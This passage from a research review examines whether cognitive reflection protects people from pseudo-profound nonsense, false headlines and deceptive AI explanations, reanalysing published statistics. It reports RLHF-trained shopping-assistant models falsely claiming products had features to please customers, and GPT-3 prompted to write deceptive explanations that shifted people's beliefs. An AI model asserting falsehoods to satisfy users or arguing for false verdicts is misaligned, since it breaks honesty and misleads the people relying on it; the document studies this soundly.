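Real people resemble Ana and Ben to some extent. Ratings of nonsense and of quotations correlated at 0.38 in Pennycook and colleagues' third study and at 0.43 in their fourth. Pfattheicher and Schindler found a correlation of 0.52. They call their comparison sentences "mundane", but the example they give is one of the motivational quotations, and the average rating of 3.16 also fits quotations. If ratings follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that 62% to 67% of people who rate nonsense above average also rate quotations above average, compared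 with 50% if the two were unrelated. A high receptivity score therefore partly reflects a general enthusiasm for profound-sounding sentences, and a study that reports only receptivity can't show how much.

### Are reflective people more discerning?

A trait can be related to sensitivity only if it is related differently to the two kinds of rating. Write N for a person's average rating of nonsense, M for their average rating of meaningful sentences, and T for the trait. The correlation between the trait and sensitivity is then

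$$r_{(M-N),T} = \frac{s_M\,r_{MT} - s_N\,r_{NT}}{\sqrt{s_M^2 + s_N^2 - 2\,r_{MN}\,s_M s_N}}$$

where each s is a standard deviation. In Pennycook and colleagues' fourth study, good reasoners gave lower ratings to the nonsense (−0.21) but also to the quotations (−0.14). The standard deviations were 0.82 for nonsense and 0.67 for quotations, so the top of the fraction is 0.67 × (−0.14) + 0.82 × 0.21 = 0.078. The bottom is 0.81, and the result is 0.10. Most of the apparent advantage of good reasoners disappears because they were harder to impress in general.

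The table compares that result with four others. Two come from *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, in which Majima, Walker and colleagues (2022) gave the same kinds of sentences to 200 Americans and 201 Japanese people. The sensitivity figures for these two samples come from the formula above. Pennycook and colleagues used the reasoning-error problems, and the other researchers used the CRT.

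| Sample | Correlation with ratings of nonsense | Correlation with ratings of meaningful sentences | Correlation with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, third study (114 Americans) | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, fourth study (232 Americans) | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Erlandsson and colleagues (1,015 Swedes) | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Majima and colleagues (200 Americans) | −0.38 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
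| Majima and colleagues (201 Japanese) | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

In the American samples, reflective people gave lower ratings to both kinds of sentence, especially the nonsense. That looks like a mixture of discernment and general scepticism. Familiarity with Chopra's style may also have weakened the correlations with sensitivity. When Pennycook and colleagues excluded everyone who knew who he was, they rose to 0.31 and 0.19.

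The Swedish result is the best evidence that reflective people are more discerning, since they rated the nonsense lower and the meaningful sentences higher. The sample is also the largest, and it comes from a roughly representative panel of the population. But some of the effect probably comes from people who rushed. Someone who clicks through a survey will rate all the sentences alike, which gives a sensitivity near zero, and will also miss the CRT problems. Sensitivity correlated at 0.40 with the time people spent on the whole survey. The published correlations imply that the correlation between the CRT and sensitivity falls from 0.42 to about 0.33 among people who took equally long, and to about 0.24 among people who are equally numerate.

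The Japanese result is harder to explain. Japanese and American participants found the nonsense equally profound on average (2.58 and 2.60) and did about equally well on the CRT. But among the Japanese participants, CRT scores were almost unrelated to ratings of nonsense, and the slightly negative figure for sensitivity is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because Japanese participants with higher CRT scores did give lower ratings to banal sentences such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" (−0.40).

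Majima and colleagues suggest that the CRT partly measures willingness to go against the norms of one's own culture, and that those norms differ between cultures. The nonsense may also read differently in Japanese. It's hard to choose between these explanations from a single study, but we can't assume the link between reflection and receptivity holds outside the West.

A Norwegian study also found no clear link, but it had too few participants to provide strong evidence. *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?* (Mækelæ, Moritz and Pfuhl, 2018) reports a correlation of −0.15 between CRT scores and receptivity among 71 students, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.09. Vocabulary did predict receptivity in this sample (−0.27), much as it had in Canada and the United States.

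### What else receptivity predicts

Receptive people also tend to hold beliefs that conflict with science. In Pennycook and colleagues' fourth study, receptivity correlated at 0.30 with belief in the paranormal, 0.24 with belief in alternative medicine and 0.17 with belief in conspiracies. Sensitivity predicted less belief in the paranormal (−0.21) but had almost no relation to belief in alternative medicine (−0.08) or conspiracies (−0.03). Belief in conspiracies correlated as strongly with higher ratings of genuine quotations (0.17) as with receptivity, so its link with receptivity seems to reflect a general readiness to be impressed.

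Studies of misinformation leave the same question open. Majima and colleagues cite earlier work that linked receptivity to belief in false news. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between Bullshit Receptivity and Willingness to Share Misinformation*, surveyed 582 women in China about five false headlines on climate change, one of which called global warming a conspiracy theory. Women who scored one point higher on receptivity were 0.38 points more willing to share the headlines, on a five-point scale. Belief in the headlines statistically accounted for more than half of this difference. The study included no true headlines, so it didn't test how well the women could tell true headlines from false ones.

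In *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY* (Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer, 2024), 92 people, mostly young adults, rated the appeal of fraudulent investment pitches and of persuasion tactics that should serve as warnings. People more receptive to profound-sounding nonsense found them more appealing, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.27). Someone who finds every investment attractive would also score as susceptible to fraud. In a separate sample of 213 people aged 24 to 78, older adults were less taken in by the nonsense than younger ones, partly because they knew more words.

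Near the end of their survey, Erlandsson and colleagues offered to give five kronor to charity if participants answered extra questions instead of finishing. People who rated the nonsense lower were more likely to continue, and so were people who rated the meaningful sentences, which were real quotations, higher. The two ratings were positively correlated, yet higher ratings of each predicted opposite choices. If both had simply measured enthusiasm, they should have predicted the same choice. The pattern mostly remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, education and time spent. Adjusting for time matters because someone in a hurry would both refuse the extra questions and rate the sentences carelessly.

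All of these studies used sentences that imitate spiritual writing. Pennycook and colleagues treat this as one kind of bullshit among many and warn that other kinds may appeal to different people. This seems likely for scientific and corporate nonsense, because readers bring different knowledge to them. A physicist will see at once that a sentence about "quantum coherence" in a skin cream is empty, and an office worker may have learned to ignore talk of "leveraging synergies", but neither is necessarily better at spotting empty spiritual prose. AI explanations usually sound technical or businesslike, so a score based on New Age vocabulary may be poor at predicting who will be impressed by them.

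### Language models and nonsense

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues had GPT-4 and five other language models rate pseudo-profound, motivational and mundane statements on the original scale (*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, 2023). GPT-4 gave the pseudo-profound statements an average of 3.70, while people had given them 2.56. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but showing it one or three examples of rated sentences brought its ratings down to the human level.

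Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below 3 as "not profound", and so conclude that people recognized the nonsense and GPT-4 didn't. Pennycook and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion about people from almost the same average. Since 2 means "somewhat profound", an average of 2.56 hardly means that people rejected the statements. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's is more informative than whether each falls above or below 3.

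GPT-4 also overrated the motivational and mundane statements, by a similar amount. Like Ana, it rated everything highly but still rated the quotations above the nonsense. Two other models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna, overrated only the nonsense, which is a failure to discriminate. The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 2. The version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people like, gave higher ratings. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

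Models produce bullshit as well as rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, returned to Frankfurt's definition and tried to measure a model's indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with how likely it rates the same statement to be true when it answers a multiple-choice question:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to the statement, y is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between them across many statements. A model that always asserts what it rates as likely has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. A model that systematically asserts the opposite has a correlation near −1, but its index is also near 0 because its lies still depend on what it rates as likely. If the model's assertions are unrelated to its probabilities, the index is 1. Whether these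 probabilities count as beliefs is disputed, but the index only requires them to be a consistent point of comparison.

Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, one model claimed that the product had it in 21% of cases before the training and 85% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth but had done little to confuse it about what was true.

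They also sorted misleading text into four types. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, such as praise for a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim. Unverified claims come without evidence. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, such as by citing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks.

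People barely agreed on which texts were examples of these types. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another AI model labeled most of the data, and it reportedly matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. It matched perfectly where at least 80% of the raters agreed, but those are the easy cases, and matching the majority means little when raters are almost evenly split.

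Such low agreement would be a problem for any study of who notices AI bullshit, because researchers couldn't be sure which texts were bullshit. Some of the disagreement may come from stable differences between people, such as receptivity, and some from unclear definitions or careless rating. A study could separate these by having the same people rate texts on two occasions and checking whether the same raters are lenient both times.

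### From empty sentences to wrong arguments

A direct test would give people the receptivity scale and then ask them to judge sound and flawed AI explanations. A search of computer science preprints found no such study, though psychology journals may contain one. Without such a study, the case that receptivity predicts how well people judge AI explanations rests on an analogy between empty sentences and bad arguments, which is weak in places.

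A reader can reject "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" by asking what would have to be the case for it to be true and noticing that there is no answer. For the day 5 argument in the sourdough puzzle to be true, the starter would have to grow by the same amount every day. To reject this argument, the reader also has to compare that condition with the fact that the starter doubles.

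The two tasks also seem to draw on different knowledge. Vocabulary predicted receptivity in Canada, the United States and Norway, but it won't help with problems about doubling. A large vocabulary is also little help in resisting the AI system's explanation of the Newsmax headline, because the explanation uses only ordinary words.

Liang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters in practice. They estimated how much each of the four types of misleading text lowered the value of the choices evaluators made after talking to the shopping assistant. Empty rhetoric, the type closest to pseudo-profound statements, had no reliable effect. Paltering lowered the value by 0.49 points on their scale before RLHF and by 0.89 after it, and unverified claims lowered it by more than half a point in both cases. Someone very good at spotting empty phrases would therefore have been protected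 mainly against the type that did no measurable harm.

Receptivity could still matter when grand language hides a gap in an argument. To test this, researchers could write each explanation in four versions, sound or flawed and in plain or grand language. If grand language misleads receptive people, they should accept more of the flawed explanations than less receptive people do when the wording is grand, but not when it is plain. If they accept more flawed explanations in either wording, the scale is probably measuring weaker reasoning or a general readiness to agree, and their ratings of the sound explanations would help distinguish the two.

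## Do reflective people reject bad explanations when no AI is involved?

Psychologists studied how people judge bad arguments long before chatbots could write them, and their results give a benchmark. If reflective people often accept a bad argument when no AI is involved, they will probably accept some of the same arguments from an AI system.

### True conclusions from bad arguments

All living things need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are living things. Many people accept arguments like this because they already believe the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Concrete needs water to set, so the same reasoning would prove that concrete is alive. The argument would work if the first premise were that only living things need water.

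Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. It could also affect how people read AI explanations. In the billiard-ball example, a reader who already knew the answer would have had little reason to check the AI system's wrong figure for Mount Everest.

Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, gave 506 students at the University of Zagreb a ten-item CRT and four syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. All four had believable conclusions that didn't follow from the premises. The students rejected 2.1 of the four on average, and those with higher CRT scores rejected more (r = 0.55). This correlation is stronger than the one between CRT scores and ratings of pseudo-profound statements in any of the samples above.

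The students also took a numeracy test with no tempting wrong answers. They had to work out, for example, how many times on average a five-sided die will land on an odd number in 50 throws (30). After correction for measurement error, scores on this test predicted rejection of the bad arguments about as well as CRT scores did (0.68 against 0.66). So the correlation with the CRT doesn't show that people find the flaw by resisting a tempting first answer. Erceg and colleagues suspect that people who do well on either test are careful from the start, as well as good at maths.

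Since all four syllogisms were invalid, the result could reflect blanket scepticism. In *Better but still biased*, Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by mixing valid and invalid arguments. They asked 191 University of Waterloo students to judge 64 syllogisms, of which half were valid and half had believable conclusions. The syllogisms used invented words so that students couldn't judge the premises by what they knew. In one valid argument, no birds are pinds and some pinds are parrots, so some parrots are not birds. In an invalid one, some haddocks are curges and no curges are fish, so some fish are not haddocks.

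The researchers measured analytic style with a combined score on the CRT and two other sets of problems that have tempting wrong answers. The table shows how often students in the upper and lower halves of this score accepted each kind of argument.

| Argument | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 81% | 86% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 75% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 53% | 69% |
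| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 31% | 35% |

The more analytic half of the students accepted more of the valid arguments and fewer of the invalid ones than the less analytic half. Both halves accepted about 60% of the arguments overall, so the more analytic students were more discerning, not just harder to persuade. For believable conclusions, the average acceptance rates give a d′ of roughly 0.80 in the upper half and 0.58 in the lower half, compared with 1.17 and 0.46 for unbelievable conclusions.

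Still, the upper half accepted 53% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. An AI system that argues for a tempting wrong answer would do the most damage with arguments like these. The upper half were more accurate when the conclusion was unbelievable (72% correct, against 64% when it was believable), while the lower half got about 59% right in both cases. Trippas and colleagues suggest that an unbelievable conclusion may make some people sceptical, which leads them to check the argument.

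The researchers also measured cognitive ability, using a vocabulary test and problems that had no tempting answer. Ability and thinking style each predicted accuracy after adjustment for the other, but only style predicted how far students relied on believability. The ability tests were short, and the researchers acknowledge that problems like the CRT also require ability, so they could only roughly separate ability from style.

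### Irrelevant brain science

Some bad explanations only restate the finding they are supposed to explain. For example, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A circular explanation would be that this happens because people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate good explanations and circular ones like this. Some explanations also included an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as a mention of scans pointing to circuits in the frontal lobes.

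The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that people with no training in neuroscience found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant remark, but the remark did not affect their ratings of the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course responded the same way. Weisberg and colleagues compared people by training and did not measure a reasoning trait, so their results don't show whether reflective people were less impressed.

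In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the remark had also made the circularity harder to notice, because it lengthened the explanation, interrupted it, and moved the circular part into its own sentence. In four experiments with 385 students, they put the remark at the end instead and compared it with superfluous remarks from social science and the natural sciences. The neuroscience remarks raised ratings more than the others did, for both good and circular explanations. Adding pictures of brains did not raise ratings further.

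Fernandez-Duque and colleagues measured reasoning with the original three-item CRT and two sets of syllogisms, one about familiar things and one with invented words. They found no sign that students who reasoned better were less swayed by the neuroscience remarks. This result concerns how much the remarks raised ratings, so it doesn't mean that reflective students couldn't tell good explanations from circular ones. In the first experiment, each student also read only three explanations of each type, too few to measure one person's susceptibility reliably, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

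*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up by Weisberg's group, found that people were also more satisfied by longer explanations, although length did not account for the effect of neuroscience. That effect may be small. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* repeated the original study with students and then online. According to a summary on the website The Field Guide, the 430 people in the online study rated good explanations above bad ones whether or not they mentioned the brain, and the irrelevant remarks about the brain changed ratings very little. If most people are barely affected, being more reflective can make little difference.

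### Nonsense equations and empty reasons

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran a similar test with mathematics. He asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two published studies, one on food sharing among islanders and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rate the quality of each study from 0 to 100. For each reader, one of the two abstracts ended with an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols in the equation corresponded to nothing in the abstract.

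The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but its effect depended on the reader's field. People with degrees in the humanities or social science rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher. People in other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher, though this figure is imprecise because the group had only 31 people. People with degrees in maths, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference well within chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers.

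Eriksson did not measure a reasoning trait either. Science graduates may be more reflective than others, but a simpler explanation is that they understood the equation well enough to see it was irrelevant. Eriksson notes that the neuroscience experts in Weisberg's study were also unimpressed by irrelevant neuroscience. Subject knowledge may protect people here, as vocabulary seems to protect them from pseudo-profound statements.

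The best-known empty reason comes from an experiment at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask people about to use the machine whether she could go first. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost as many as when she said she was in a rush (94%). Langer and her colleagues called the empty reason "placebic" because it has the form of a reason but no content. AI researchers have borrowed the idea.

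When the asker had 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed whether or not she gave the empty reason, compared with 42% when she said she was in a rush. So people seem to have paid attention to the reason when agreeing would take more of their time. The percentages are rough, because the study split only 120 people among six conditions. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were less willing to agree to a small request if the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have been listening to some extent.

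*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites Langer's study as evidence that people prefer longer explanations. It is weak evidence for that, because someone who lets a stranger make five copies may just be polite. Langer and her colleagues also didn't measure reflection or need for cognition, so their result doesn't show which people are more likely to be fooled by empty reasons.

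### True and false headlines

Headlines are a less direct comparison because they state a claim with little or no argument, so judging them depends more on what people already know. But many more people have judged headlines than explanations in experiments, and the headline studies usually include true headlines as well as false ones.

For *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 3,446 Americans to rate the accuracy of true and false political headlines. People with higher CRT scores rated false headlines as less accurate and were better at telling them from true ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. When the paper first appeared online, Pennycook told the news site PsyPost (2018) that people who fell for false news were "just being lazy cognitively".

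The data don't fully justify the word "lazy." PsyPost reports that the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, but intelligence could still explain why some people judged better. In the Australian study of implausible beliefs, people who endorsed such claims spent longer on the CRT than people who didn't, which also gives some reason to doubt that they were lazy.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test that pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. People judged about 68% of headlines correctly, and the average d′ was 1.19. The researchers then estimated how d′ and the general readiness to call headlines true varied with CRT scores and other characteristics.

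Discernment (d′) was 0.66 higher among people one standard deviation above the average CRT score than among people one standard deviation below it, or 0.33 per standard deviation. No other personal characteristic in the model had as large an effect. Democrats had an advantage of 0.42, and older people had an advantage of 0.38. People with high CRT scores were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false, with a difference of 0.19 in the criterion.

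For an average headline, the model's coefficients imply that the low scorers would believe about 36% of false headlines and 69% of true ones, while the high scorers would believe about 19% and 74%. The high scorers' advantage comes mostly from rejecting false news, but they also believe slightly more of the true news, so they aren't just more sceptical.

This is strong evidence that CRT scores predict discernment, though the reason is less clear. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT scores, so the researchers filled in the average. Their model included education but no intelligence test. Education made no clear difference to discernment. This is only weak evidence against an explanation based on general ability, because years of schooling are a crude measure of how well someone reasons.

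### Do reflective people argue for their own side?

People can also use their reasoning skills to defend what they already believe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people want to keep their group's views on politically charged questions, and that good reasoners are better at finding ways to do so. If he is right, reflection could make people worse at judging arguments that suit their side. This idea is appealing because surveys in the United States find that the most cognitively sophisticated partisans tend to disagree with each other the most, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) describe in *Bayesian or biased?*

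*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea by giving 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The number 223 stands out and makes the cream look effective. But 75% of the patients who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so patients did better without the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

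More numerate people interpreted the skin cream data more accurately. When the data were about a handgun ban, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones did. Kahan had earlier found something similar with the CRT. He told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told others the reverse. People thought the test more valid when told that their own side scored higher, especially if they had scored well themselves.

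Tappin and colleagues object that experiments of this kind have several limitations that make the results hard to interpret. One general difficulty is that opposing partisans start with different beliefs about the facts. In Bayesian reasoning, a person multiplies their prior odds by the strength of the new evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

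Suppose Carla puts the odds that handgun bans reduce crime at 4 to 1, and Dev puts them at 1 to 4. Both read a study whose result is twice as likely if the bans work as if they don't. Carla's odds become 8 to 1 (89%) and Dev's become 1 to 2 (33%). They still disagree, although both doubled their odds in response to the evidence. Either could also reasonably suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts much of what they know. If reflective people have read more about the subject and hold firmer prior beliefs, they could disagree more without biased reasoning.

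This doesn't fully explain Kahan's result, because participants had to say what the table showed, whatever they thought of gun control. But surprise could still explain some of it. The students in Trippas and colleagues' study had no political stake in parrots or haddocks, yet the more analytic ones reasoned better when the conclusion was unbelievable. A numerate person may recheck an unwelcome answer on handguns because it looks wrong, but have no reason to recheck a welcome one. The result would be partisan even if she weren't trying to protect her group's views.

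Sultan and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, especially if they had high CRT scores. The table shows what the study's coefficients imply for people one standard deviation below and above the average CRT score. "Congenial" headlines are one standard deviation more favourable to the reader's side than average, and "uncongenial" headlines are one standard deviation less.

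| Headline | Believed by low scorers | Believed by high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 73% | 80% |
| True, uncongenial | 64% | 66% |
| False, congenial | 39% | 23% |
| False, uncongenial | 33% | 15% |

The gap in belief between congenial and uncongenial headlines is larger for high scorers, as Kahan would predict. For true headlines it is 14 percentage points among high scorers and 9 among low scorers, and for false headlines it is 8 and 6. But high scorers are also much less likely to believe false headlines, even those that suit their side. Their stronger partisan leaning reduces their advantage only slightly.

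Even this partisan effect is uncertain. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because it is small, and they note that studies with large, representative samples had not found it. Researchers have also tested the idea with different measures, such as numeracy, education and intelligence, which may not have the same effects.

Partisan bias in general is less disputed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that conservatives find misinformation from conservative sources more accurate than liberals do, and that the reverse holds for liberal sources. Part of the reason is that people consider their own side's sources more credible, a mistake that requires no skill at argument.

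Researchers in 2026 are still debating whether reflection makes partisan bias worse. For news headlines, it seems to do so slightly at most. Kahan's view that reflection worsens bias could still hold for subjects such as gun control, where people often have arguments ready and reading the evidence takes some skill.

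## Are reflective people protected from deceptive AI explanations?

People with high CRT scores are better than others at telling true headlines from false ones when they judge alone. But an AI system's argument may make a false headline seem to hold up when they check it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reflection still helps, and found that deceptive explanations misled reflective people about as much as everyone else.

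### What the explanations did to belief

Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (false) to 5 (true), before and after seeing the AI system's verdict. The 2024 preprint covers 589 Americans who rated news headlines and 610 who rated trivia, while the 2025 conference paper focuses on the headlines. In the headline group, 289 people saw only the verdict and 300 also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong, which the researchers told participants at the end.

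GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the explanations. To get a deceptive one, the researchers gave it a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because", or gave it a true headline and had it explain why the headline was false. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", it produced a claim about a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. The researchers generated several explanations for each headline, used an algorithm to pick the best ones, and did the fact-checking themselves.

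The table shows average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper's appendix.

| AI feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| False verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| False verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Compared with a correct verdict, a false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. With explanations, the differences grew to 1.03 and 1.41, and people ended up believing the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. The verdict alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the effect, and a verdict without an explanation contains no reasoning for a reflective person to find fault with.

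The paper reports that the added effect of deceptive explanations was 0.32 points for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. The first figure is right, but the second comes from misreading the statistical model. In that model, −0.72 is the difference between the added effects on true and false headlines, so the added effect on true headlines is 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40. Deceptive explanations still made people less accurate about both kinds of headline, but the extra harm for true ones was only slightly more than half of what the paper reports.

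Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed ratings by 0.29 points more for false headlines and 0.40 points more for true ones. But ratings often started nearer the correct end of the scale, so deceptive explanations could change them more. If someone rates a false headline 1.5, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most 0.5 points, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3.5. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-3's arguments for false verdicts were better than its arguments for correct ones.

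The results were different for trivia, where deceptive explanations had no clear effect beyond that of the false verdict, Danry and colleagues report in the preprint. The verdict alone raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, a bigger effect than it had on headlines. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading. People may also know less about trivia, and so be more willing to take the AI's word on, for example, how many elevators the Empire State Building has. Participants rated their knowledge of the false trivia at 2.25 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for the false headlines.

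### Did reflection help?

After the main task, participants took a three-item CRT. The researchers tested whether scores changed the effect of false verdicts and deceptive explanations. None of these interactions was statistically significant, and in the preprint's abstract they write that cognitive reflection does "not necessarily protect" people. A non-significant result can also come from a study too imprecise to detect a real benefit, so the size of the benefit that the data can't rule out matters too.

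For false headlines, the added effect of a deceptive explanation was 0.13 points larger per standard deviation of CRT score (p = 0.15). A larger effect here means that the explanation misled people more. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 0.09, and an approximate 95% interval is

$$0.13 \pm 1.96 \times 0.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -0.05 \text{ to } 0.31$$

A negative number would mean that reflective people are protected, but the interval allows for at most 0.05 points of protection out of an added effect of 0.32. The data are much more compatible with reflective people being somewhat more susceptible to the explanations, though they don't establish that either.

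The result for true headlines is harder to interpret because its sign differs between the paper's text and its appendix table. The text gives 0.25 (p = 0.15), with an interval of about −0.08 to 0.58, which would suggest that reflective people held on to true beliefs better. The table gives −0.25, with an interval of about −0.58 to 0.08. The table is probably right, because the text and tables also differ on the sign of a result on logical validity, and there the table fits the other published averages better.

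The −0.25 is again a difference between true and false headlines. The estimate for true headlines is 0.13 − 0.25 = −0.12, so explanations lowered reflective people's belief in true headlines slightly more than other people's. If the errors in the estimates for true and false headlines are unrelated, the interval for this estimate runs from about −0.40 to 0.16. A useful benefit is still possible for true headlines, since 0.16 would be a large part of the 0.40 points by which explanations lowered belief in them.

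These figures cover only what the explanation adds to the verdict. The combined effect of the verdict and explanation is more relevant to whether reflection protects people. The next table shows how final ratings changed with each standard deviation of CRT score, again calculated from the appendix.

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
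| Correct verdict with explanation | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| False verdict only | −0.16 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| False verdict with deceptive explanation | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

Reflective people had the largest advantage over others when the AI gave a false verdict without reasons. In that condition, each standard deviation of reflection went with ratings of false headlines that were 0.16 points lower. With a deceptive explanation, the difference was only 0.05 points. This fits the idea that an explanation gives reflective people the justification they would otherwise have found missing, but the differences between conditions are well within chance. Averaged over correct and false feedback, each standard deviation of reflection went with a gap between ratings of true and false headlines that was about 0.10 points wider, whether or not people saw explanations. So reflective people seem to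 have been slightly more discerning overall.

Among people who saw explanations, switching from an honest to a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 1.03 points at an average CRT score, and by 1.06 points one standard deviation higher. The paper gives no standard error for this difference of 0.03, but a rough one can be worked out. Different people were in the explanation and verdict-only groups, so the squared errors of the two groups should add up to the squared error of the interaction:

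$$s \approx \sqrt{0.09^2 - 0.07^2} \approx 0.06$$

Here 0.07 is the standard error in the verdict-only group, and the interval is about −0.08 to 0.14. At the end of the interval most favorable to reflection, one standard deviation of CRT score would remove 0.08 points from a rise of 1.03, or about 8%. The same calculation for false trivia gives an estimate of −0.02 and a best case of 0.13 points out of 1.20. So for false statements, the evidence that reflection offers little protection is stronger than a few non-significant p-values would suggest.

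The test's short length can't explain much of this result. A three-item CRT measures cognitive reflection imprecisely, which makes any true relation look weaker. The six-item test in the false-memory study had an alpha of 0.82, and a standard formula gives about 0.70 for a test half as long. Correcting for that would increase the coefficients by about a fifth, so the best-case coefficient for false headlines would rise from 0.08 to 0.10. Fatigue or annoyance after 20 rounds with an unreliable AI system could weaken the relation further.

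The small number of headlines is a bigger worry. The notes to the tables show that the researchers adjusted the standard errors for repeated participants and headlines, although they say in the methods section that they assume independent errors, which would be wrong for 20 ratings from one person. The adjustment works best with many headlines, and the study had 28, of which only 11 were false. The intervals above may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

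Danry and colleagues suggest that people defer to anything labeled as AI instead of reflecting as they usually would. They also suggest a ceiling effect, in which reflective people already judge headlines so well that they have little room to improve. But the ratings left a lot of room for improvement. After deceptive explanations, people rated both true and false headlines near the middle of the scale, and they rated the false ones as more likely to be true.

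Deference is more plausible, but the published analysis can't confirm it because the tables relate CRT scores only to ratings made after the feedback. High scorers are usually better at judging headlines. If they were better before the feedback and lost that advantage afterwards, the AI was probably the cause. If they had no advantage to begin with, the likely explanation is the three-item test or the choice of headlines. The researchers collected the first ratings and have published their data, so someone could check whether high scorers started with an advantage.

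### Bad logic and false facts

Reflection might also have failed because the explanations contained few mistakes that people could find by reflecting. One true headline reported that Biden had visited American troops in Poland. According to GPT-3's deceptive explanation, he had visited troops in Germany but never in Poland. The headline would be false if this were true, so only someone who had followed the news could tell that the explanation was wrong.

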